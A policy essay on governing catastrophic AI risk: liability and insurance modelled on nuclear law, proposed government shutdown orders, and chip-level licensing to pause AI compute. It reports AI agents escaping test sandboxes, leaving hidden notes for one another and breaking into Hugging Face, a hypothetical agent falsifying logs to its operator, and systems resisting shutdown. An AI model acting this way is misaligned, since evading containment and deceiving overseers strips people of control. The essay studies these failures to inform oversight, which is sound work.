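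Congress passed the act for ten years to help the nuclear industry get started. Congress has since extended it five times, most recently in 2024, and the authority to cover new reactors now runs until the end of 2065, 108 years after the act was passed. Reactors already covered keep their protection for as long as they operate. The industry still says that nobody would build new reactors without the act.

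### Copying the nuclear model for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed a similar system for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. Nobody else would be liable, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study how disasters might happen, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, as he argues they have done for nuclear power. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act has no insurance requirement, pool or cap, so victims of a very large disaster could win in court but recover only a small part of their losses.

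A direct copy of Price-Anderson would give developers very little reason to take care. In the second layer, the owner of the failed reactor pays no more per reactor than everyone else. Suppose six AI developers shared a $15 billion layer equally, with $500 million of private insurance beneath it. Each could owe $2.5 billion after a disaster. For the developer in the example, installing the safeguards would reduce its expected payment by $12.5 million and its insurance premium by about $2.5 million. Together, that is far less than the $100 million the safeguards would save it under strict liability without such a scheme.

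The nuclear industry depends less on liability because an owner whose reactor melts down loses an expensive plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor. US developers do not need a licence to train a frontier model. An AI version of the nuclear scheme would therefore have to make the responsible developer pay much more than the others, or come with strong regulation. Trout himself says that insurance cannot replace regulation.

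Other differences count against copying the nuclear scheme for AI. Reactors are large, fixed and few, unlike copies of an open-weight model. Insurance is also meant for accidents, and Trout does not expect it to reduce deliberate attacks, which include some of the worst possible uses of AI.

Small developers are the most likely to be judgment-proof, so compulsory insurance could change their behaviour the most, but they may be unable to afford it. At the example's 1% risk, $20 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, and Trout put the French developer Mistral's annual revenue at about $30 million in 2025. Exempting such companies would leave out the ones least able to pay for a disaster.

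The cap may be the hardest part to undo. If investors fund AI companies because the law limits their losses, those companies will have a strong reason to defend the limit when it is due to expire, even if the damage their models could do has grown far beyond it. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring insurance from the start without limiting liability. Victims could then claim the developer's remaining assets after the insurance ran out.

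## Government orders to shut down a model

A government issues a shutdown order when an official decides that an AI system has become dangerous. The order legally requires the company that runs the system to slow it down, suspend it or switch it off. It is meant to stop harm while it is still happening, whereas damages and insurance pay for harm afterwards.

The European Union already has a power of this kind. The US has no law designed for the purpose, only several proposals. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

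### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, and ran them with reduced safeguards in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. Some of the test tasks may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They left notes for one another on an internal server, found a way onto the internet and began to divide up the work.

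OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The agents were back on the internet a day later.

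Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether its data had been affected. After another internal alert on July 19, OpenAI investigated and found evidence that the attacker was its own model.

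OpenAI then stopped the tests quickly but took longer to stop the model. By July 23 staff reported that everything running on that family of models was off. On July 29 they found another version still running and shut it down. So the company needed ten days from the alert to stop every version it knew of, even though the models ran on its own computers and nobody disputed its authority.

A shutdown order could leave defenders without the model they were using to fight an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes defenders in a similar position. They had over 17,000 recorded actions to analyse and tried to use leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take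 days.

### The steps of an order

The incident brought the Kill Switch Act publicity but did not shape its design. The copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything. The table compares the bill's procedure with what happened at OpenAI.

| Step | Kill Switch Act | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No duty to monitor | Agents back online on July 8; alert on July 19 |
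| Report | To the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of an incident | Told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
| Finding | The secretary of homeland security determines that a covered incident has occurred | OpenAI's own investigation |
| Order | Action proportionate to the incident, from suspending an account to a full shutdown | OpenAI's own decision |
| Execution | As soon as practicable; the company also preserves the weights and records and warns users | Most of the model family off by July 23, another version on July 29 |
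| Check | Government audit, inspection or other forensic review | Internal investigation, with outside advisers |
| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | None needed |
| Restart | No rule | OpenAI decides separately for each use |

The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

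A covered incident occurs when an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Behavior that the developer or operator did not intend also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage. The bill also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal they did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

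Most of these incidents involve no injury, so the government could act before a disaster, but only after an incident has occurred. Tests showing that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon would not alone justify an order. It is also unclear whether a terrorist's use of an obedient model would count, because the definition depends on what the developer or operator intended and does not mention users.

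The 15-day reporting deadline is slow for this kind of emergency. If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as a covered incident, its report would have been due on July 12, when the agents were already spreading through Hugging Face's systems. Illinois's SB 315 allows 72 hours, which would have made the report due on June 30, eight days before the agents got back online. But neither deadline would have helped unless staff had recognised the alert as reportable, and they had just decided that it did not justify stopping a test.

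### Whether the bill would have applied

The bill would probably not have covered the model that did most of the damage, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and that pass a $500 million revenue test. OpenAI kept this model to itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part, would have been more likely to pass the revenue test, depending on how officials counted the previous year's revenue.

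The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI could answer that the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

The Department of Homeland Security could add internal models to the bill's coverage, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, taking account of models' capabilities and how developers release their weights. It could not change the exception for testing in the same way, because that exception is in the definition of an incident. Congress would do better to limit the exception to tests that stay inside their controlled environment.

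For now, few companies would be covered. A lawyer told TechTarget that the revenue threshold was "very, very high", which should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI.

### Making a company comply

Officials would normally have to rely on the company to carry out an order, as DW pointed out in its coverage of the bill. The fine for disobeying is up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million. A fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company with more than $7.3 billion a year in revenue from one model, or $20 million a day, could lose more by switching it off than it would pay in fines.

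The comparison somewhat exaggerates a company's temptation to keep a model running, since stopping it also saves the cost of running it. The attorney general could also go to court, and executives who defied a judge would risk punishment for contempt. But fines come only after notice and a hearing, and a lawsuit also takes time, so neither would force a reluctant company to act within an hour.

### Where a stop can be applied

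A large AI system runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an analysis published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a range of points where somebody could intervene. Each point has an "intervention owner", who has technical control over it and may have no connection with the developer.

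*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, examines who would have to act and what could go wrong. It arranges the options in escalating steps, with cutting off the electricity as the last resort. The table combines the two analyses.

| Where | Who controls it | What else may stop | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer or the company hosting the model | One user's work, or every customer's | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
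| Network | Cloud companies, internet carriers and exchanges | Other services that use the same connections | One missed connection can be enough |
| Chip | The data centre operator | Other work on that chip | The system is running on other chips too |
| Data centre | The operator, perhaps under a court order | Every other customer's work at the site | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
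| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Everything at the site without backup power | Backup generators keep the computers on |

A broader shutdown disrupts more uninvolved people because AI systems share equipment with other users. Suspending a criminal's account affects one person, while disconnecting the data centre also stops the work of customers who have never used the model, some of whom may be hospitals or banks.

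How broad a shutdown must be depends partly on how much officials know. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal using a commercial model, whom a company can block by account or internet address, with an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing. Stopping the agent may require several broad measures and the cooperation of several companies. Late detection therefore delays the shutdown and makes it more disruptive.

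Cutting a data centre's electricity is an unreliable last resort for shutting down a model. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and they cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. If a company refused to act, the government's realistic option would be to go to court. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

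Other proposals would build the control into the chips themselves, so that they stop working unless they keep receiving permission.

### Copies the order cannot reach

OpenAI's agents accessed other companies' systems, but OpenAI could stop them because it controlled the model they ran on. Colgan and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a medium-sized firm licenses a closed model from its developer, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments that it calls consulting fees. It sends its operator false activity logs and creates login credentials that nobody has listed.

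Here the developer cannot shut down the agent. Its licence limits what the firm may build but gives it no control over the finished agent or the computers it runs on. The firm would not know that it needed to act. The Kill Switch Act probably would not cover the firm either, since it is unlikely to earn $500 million from the agent. Officials would have to find the data centre and persuade or compel its operator to disconnect the right machines.

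Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in many more places. Colgan and colleagues do not expect a power cut to work if an agent can move to new computers faster than people can find it.

A government order cannot shut down copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. An order against a closed model can keep a dangerous capability out of circulation only until open models catch up, which currently takes about half a year for cyberattacks. In its account of the incident, OpenAI warned that other companies' models, including open ones, would soon have abilities comparable to those its agents had used.

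This limits the power less than it may seem to. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who considers a worldwide shutdown "almost impossible" but a local one technically trivial. Vermeer thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. For example, if only one copy of a model is attacking a hospital, a government does not need to stop the others.

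### Services that depend on the model

As more organisations build a model into their work, switching it off becomes more dangerous. Suppose a hospital group uses one to check prescriptions and direct ambulances. If the model stops without warning, patients may die. Officials who foresee this may hesitate to order a shutdown, and the company can cite the same danger when it asks them not to.

The Kill Switch Act partly deals with this. When Homeland Security writes the rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a graduated response. Under a graduated response, a company might first slow the model or disable one capability, and move essential services to a backup or an earlier version before shutting down the rest. An earlier version is a good substitute if it doesn't have the same fault. Otherwise, the hospital needs another company's model or staff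 who can still do the work themselves.

The bill puts its duties on the AI company, which cannot make a hospital keep a paper procedure or train people to use it. Regulators of hospitals, power companies and other essential services would have to require such preparation separately. It would also help in an ordinary outage, so it is worth doing even if the government never orders a shutdown.

### Procedures nobody has tried

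Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems and established standards for them, but AI companies have much less experience with emergency shutdowns. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever issues an order must know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it has worked. Finding all this out during an attack could take days.

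Regular drills would reveal some of the gaps. A company could switch off a model in a test environment, time how long it took and search for versions that were still running. With such a drill, OpenAI might have found the version it missed until July 29. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down a model but does not expressly require them to practise. Its standards for shutdown procedures would be voluntary, and the government would audit a shutdown only after a company had carried out an order.

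OpenAI is trying to remove some of the human delay. Axios reports that the company aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown is attractive when agents can do in minutes what used to take attackers days, but it makes false alarms more damaging. Automation is easier to justify for an internal experiment, where a mistaken shutdown wastes some research time, than for a model that hospitals use.

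### Who decides, and on what evidence

Officials may have to decide whether to shut down a model before they have much evidence. Suppose that stopping it for a week would cost its users $2 billion but would prevent $100 billion of damage if an incident were coming. Stopping it is then worthwhile if the chance of such an incident is above 2%, so a rule that required near certainty would block many justified shutdowns. But if officials can act on a 2% chance, shutdowns based on evidence that weak will produce about 49 false alarms for every real emergency, and a dishonest official will have plenty of room to invent a reason.

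The Kill Switch Act's trigger is broad enough to cause concern. AI agents sometimes pursue goals their operators did not intend, or hide a mistake, without endangering anyone. Read literally, the bill would let the secretary treat some of these cases as covered incidents. Any order must be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole service over a minor fault. Even so, an administration that disliked a company could probably find an incident to investigate.

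The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* emphasised that the decision to shut down a model would belong to the Trump administration. The same objection would apply to any later president whom a company or its customers had reason to distrust. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that lawmakers have not settled who should use the power, what it should shut off and when its use would be justified.

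The bill also requires companies to be able to suspend individual users' accounts that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The government could use this to block a hacker in the middle of an attack, or to cut off a journalist or political opponent on a pretext. A covered incident would have to happen first, but the user need not have had any part in it. Only the company, not the user, has a right of appeal.

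A company's appeal would not suspend the order. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail automatically, and the company would have to go to court. The bill requires a report to Congress on every order but sets no deadline for it. Information that companies submit would be exempt from public records laws. The bill also sets no limit on how long an order lasts and no test a company can meet to have it lifted, so the government could keep a model shut down without taking further action.

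A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, takes the opposite approach and would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This test would protect strongly against political abuse, but the government would often fail to meet it early in an incident, when a shutdown is most useful. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face was serious and showed what such agents could do, but it would have been hard to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

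In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. A shutdown law could likewise let officials act at once and make their order expire after a similar period unless a court renewed it. This would hinder honest officials little, since two weeks is long enough to gather evidence, and would stop dishonest ones from keeping a model off indefinitely.

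### Powers in force and proposals

The EU's AI Act has been law since 2024, and the European Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. The Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate", even if nobody has been hurt. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

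The EU's power is better suited to dealing with a model that turns out to be unsafe than to stopping an attack in progress, because the Commission may begin with a formal dialogue in which the provider can offer to fix the problem. The power applies to models on the European market, so a research model that a US company uses only internally may fall outside it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
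|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers report serious incidents; no shutdown power |
| California executive order | Issued on September 18, 2026 | Advances the creation of a kill switch |
| California emergency power | Recommended on November 18, 2026 | Would allow an emergency shutdown |
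| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Would let Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate on September 16, 2026 | Would make companies have a kill switch |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | Draft | Would let the government block a model if it convinced a court |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have made developers able to shut down their models |

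California came close to requiring a shutdown capability two years before the Hugging Face incident. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) reported industry protests against the bill, SB 1047, including the complaint that developers of open-weight models could not switch off other people's copies. The final version required a company to be able to stop only the training and the copies under its own control. It did not let officials order a shutdown directly, though the state's attorney general could have gone to court.

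Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. By September 2026 he favoured a kill switch, and he issued an executive order to advance its creation. The recommendations that followed in November included an emergency shutdown power, baseline safety standards and a cap on self-improving AI. They are not legally binding, and Newsom leaves office in January.

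According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. He told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry and debate the rules first.

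Paul's objection to the procedure is reasonable, because hearings can expose problems like those with the Kill Switch Act's trigger, testing exception and missing restart rule. But waiting for hearings helps only if they take place. Kennedy complained that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for acting on AI. The day before the attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of the main AI bills to advance.

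Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of 2026. If it lapses with the other pending bills in January, its supporters can correct the text and reintroduce it.

In September, the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports the argument that stopping AI in Britain would not protect the country from superintelligence built in the US. That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch against foreign systems, but Britain could still use one to shut down a dangerous model running in a British data centre.

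### Hinton's objection and the case for having the power

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people could use a kill switch against an AI system much smarter than they are. Such a system could stop them without disabling the switch, by persuading the people in charge that using it would be a terrible mistake.

Colgan and colleagues share part of this worry, noting that a capable system might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody sees a reason for one. Gruetzemacher mentions in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) that AI systems have already resisted shutdown in some experiments. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen begin *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) with a scenario in which the AI has changed the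 passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators, but they think such science fiction makes for bad policy.

A system would find it harder to persuade several people with independent sources of information than to persuade one, and persuasion would be even less useful if a rule stopped the system automatically unless they all agreed to let it continue. These precautions might work against a system that argues somewhat better than people do. Hinton's objection remains strong in the case of a true superintelligence, which could start influencing people long before anyone considered a shutdown.

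But governments also face less capable systems, and people did stop OpenAI's agents. A legal power would be most useful where a company could stop a model but did not want to. Vermeer notes that shutting down a system disrupts a company's operations and hurts its competitive position, so a company may hesitate even when shutdown is easy. An order would take that choice away from executives who fear losing customers to a rival. It would also require the company to preserve the evidence outsiders need to find out what went wrong.

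The power to order a shutdown would have made less difference at OpenAI, which acted within a day of the July 19 alert. Its mistakes came earlier, when staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue. If OpenAI had been required to report such signs within days, and someone outside the company could have ordered a halt, that might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On this evidence, faster reporting and regular drills would help more than a larger fine for disobeying an order.

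Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A shutdown order could help when control can still be regained. For incidents in which it can't, he recommends investing in resilience immediately, so that the system has fewer things to attack.

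## Pausing AI through its chips

A shutdown order works only if somebody at the company, the cloud provider or the data centre carries it out. With a hardware licence, an AI chip would halt or slow down by default unless its authorisation to work at full capacity was renewed. To pause AI, whoever issues the licences would stop issuing them, and the pause would take effect as existing licences expired, without officials having to find the chips first.

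### What the chip checks

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes one of the more detailed designs for licensing chips. Each licence is a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip stores a matching public key, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one.

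When the chip starts up, it checks for a licence that names that chip, has a genuine signature and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before. If it finds one, it records the number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it stops and checks for another licence, and if there isn't one, it does no more computing until its owner supplies one. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

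Engineers call this method offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. Its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. Sending chips a command to switch off would be simpler, but an owner could block the command by disconnecting them. A licence that runs out has the same effect whether or not the chip is connected.

A pause takes effect slowly if licences last a long time or owners have stockpiled them. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. Existing chips may have only enough secure memory to record tens or hundreds of used licences over their lifetime. If a chip could record only 50 in five years, each licence would have to last more than five weeks, and some chips would still be running five weeks into a pause.

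### Three published designs

Petrie's 2024 design uses firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. He estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chip makers could deploy it within a year by updating chips that customers already own. Designs that need new circuits cannot be added to those chips. Owners would have to install the update, so Petrie proposes requiring it by law or making it a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips.

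The design fails if an owner can reinstall older firmware that has no licence check. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 chip prevents this. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's protection is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be needed. If the protection is inadequate, a firmware licence would still restrain companies that intended to obey the law, but a determined owner might get around it.

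*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes a much stronger design, which would need new chips. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks are spread across each chip. Each block does a simple but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as directing data left or right, and stops doing it without recent authorisation. To get authorisation, the block generates a new random number, the licensing authority signs it, and the block checks the signature, so a licence for an earlier number won't work.

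Attackers usually need to find only one way into a computer system, but to unlock a chip with Petrie's design, they would have to defeat most of its blocks without breaking the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion, such as the H100.

Nobody has shown that this works in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and classes on-chip metering, which includes Petrie's security blocks, as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari also notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface. Petrie and three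 co-authors have also proposed a single guard processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect, but an attacker would only have to defeat that one processor.

Buterin focuses more on who authorises chips to run than on their circuits. Under his scheme, industrial AI chips would contain a trusted module that lets them run only if three major international bodies all sign an authorisation every week. At least one of the bodies must have no ties to any military. A manufacturer could not just add this rule to Petrie's security blocks, because each block needs a signature on its own random number, while Buterin's scheme uses the same signature for every chip.

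| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch | Weekly signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it can reach | New ones, and old ones whose owners install the update | New ones only | New industrial ones only |
| Readiness | About a year's work, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | No prototype; 18 months to four years of development | An outline, with no circuit design |
| Security | Vulnerable to physical tampering | Strong on paper; untested | Depends on the module |
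| Who holds the keys | One or more regulators | Left open | Three international bodies |
| What one licence unlocks | One chip | One security block | Every chip |
| What starts a pause | The regulator stops issuing licences | The authority stops issuing licences | Any one of the three bodies does not sign |

### A licence for every chip or none

Under either of Petrie's designs, a regulator could renew the licences of an army or a favoured company and let everyone else's expire. Buterin's scheme is meant to prevent this. His weekly signature is not tied to any device, so the signature that keeps one laboratory's chips running also works for any other laboratory that has a copy.

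The three bodies might try to give a signature secretly to one user. To make such a signature useless, Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that it had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.

This is his response to the problem of military exemptions. A legislature can exempt its armed forces from a shutdown law by adding a sentence, but a government would need chips made without the module to exempt them from the weekly signature, and random inspections might expose those chips. That is a real obstacle for most countries, though a smaller one for a state with its own chip factories, and any army could keep a stock of older chips.

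The drawback is that the three bodies could not exempt essential users such as hospitals either. Buterin wants to cut the world's compute by 90 to 99%, but withholding a signature would stop every chip that has the module. The remaining compute would be in old chips, consumer devices and chips from makers outside the scheme, and there is no reason to expect the people who need it most to have it.

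Slowing the chips could solve much of this problem. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises full-chip kill switches as too drastic, partly because they disrupt other work on the same system, and proposes hardware that reduces AI performance by degrees. If a missing signature slowed every chip to a tenth of its normal speed, with no exemptions, a hospital could use its remaining capacity for its most urgent work, but a laboratory could also use its remaining capacity to keep training a dangerous model.

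### How much compute a pause could reach

If only new chips have the mechanism, a pause would at first affect only a small share of the world's chips. How quickly that share rises depends on how fast the stock of chips grows and how long each chip stays in use. Petrie cites research that found the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year, and he assumes in his own calculations that a chip runs for five years. The example below applies both figures to all AI chips and assumes that every new chip has the mechanism from the first day.

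After one year, about 2% of the original stock has reached the end of its life. The other 98% is still running without the mechanism, but the total stock is now 2.3 times as large. These older chips therefore make up 0.98 ÷ 2.3, or 43%, of the total, and a pause could cover the other 57%.

| Time since licensed chips went on sale | Stock doubles every ten months | Growth slows to a doubling every two years | Stock doubles every ten months, but a tenth of new compute lacks the mechanism |
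|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 57% | 31% | 52% |
| Two years | 82% | 53% | 74% |
| Four years | 98% | 86% | 88% |

At the faster growth rate, a 90% cut becomes possible after about 2.6 years and a 99% cut after about 4.4, plus the time needed to develop the mechanism. If chip makers started work now, a 90% cut would be possible in early 2031 if development took only 18 months, or in mid-2033 if it took four years. Buterin expected his stopgaps to last about five years, so a mechanism that exists only in new chips could take most or all of that time to be ready.

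The percentages also make a pause look more severe than it would be. After two years a pause could switch off 82% of the stock, but the stock would be over five times as large as when the first licensed chips went on sale. The old chips still running would provide 93% as much compute as the world had at that time, and better algorithms would let developers do more with it. A pause could undo the growth in compute since then, but it could not cut compute much further until the old chips wore out.

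If makers outside the scheme supplied a tenth of new compute, a pause could never cover more than 90% of the total, however long governments waited. Developers would also have a reason to buy as many unlicensed chips as they could before the rule took effect, and to keep them for longer than five years.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that much of the world's compute will stay outside any hardware scheme during the transition, but argues that governments need to control only the new chips coming into use, since the uncontrolled share will then fall. This is reasonable for a rule meant to last for decades, but it helps less if governments need to stop a dangerous system in 2028. For that, they would need the firmware update or ordinary legal orders covering older data centres.

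The long lead time is the main argument for starting before anybody is sure that a pause will be necessary. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this argument specifically for starting research in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a 2024 workshop. They want engineers to develop tools that governments can later choose whether to use.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

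By late 2026 the chip industry had begun to use a weaker control, which checks where chips are but does not stop them from running. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be.

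Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, though it reveals little about chips still in a lorry or a warehouse. CSET estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

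Sending inspectors is more precise, but it costs more, and smugglers can deceive them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, because the real ones had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking continuously with signal delays and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

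Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already has a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US, but it gave no starting date. The tool covers over 100,000 data-centre chips so far. For comparison, O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a single frontier developer might train a model on more than 100,000 H100 chips.

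The Chip Security Act would have the US Commerce Department write rules requiring advanced AI chips to be tracked after export, either by their location or through inventories (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). A House committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By December 9 it was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

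The act would contribute only a little to a worldwide pause. It covers exports, while most of the recent AI compute has gone to the US. It is also designed to reveal smuggling, and knowing a chip's location does not stop the chip from running. Still, officials enforcing a pause by legal order would know which foreign data centres to ask about. *5G CATS* (2026) goes further by proposing an extra hardware module that would check a chip's location through the mobile phone network and could act against a chip outside its authorised region.

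Nvidia has taken some steps toward tracking its chips but has opposed off-switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that its chips should have neither kill switches nor back doors, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's November announcement does suggest that tracking is feasible, at least for some customers,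 though it does not address Reber's objection to off-switches.

### Tampering, stolen keys and outages

Anyone who has a chip in their possession can try to physically alter it. Petrie admits that his firmware design is vulnerable to this, but thinks that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. His embedded off-switch is designed to stop a secret project with a billion dollars to spend from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a few would not defeat its purpose. Petrie treats protection against a state that works openly, and perhaps helps make the chips, as a more ambitious goal.

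Ansari argues that designers should aim for chips on which tampering leaves evidence, as it does under international inspections of nuclear material. This is a more realistic standard than chips that nobody can tamper with. It works if governments are prepared to act on the evidence. But during a one-year pause, finding altered chips in the tenth month would be too late to help much.

Thieves could also steal the signing keys and issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the pause without any tampering with the chips. Petrie proposes dividing the power to sign among several parties, keeping the keys in specialised secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. To prevent this, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in different parts of the world, although each backup would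 also need guarding.

Chips could also stop by accident if a network failed or a security block had a design fault. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to send new ones by satellite or carry them in on a storage device. He expects chip makers to handle design faults as they do those in other chip components.

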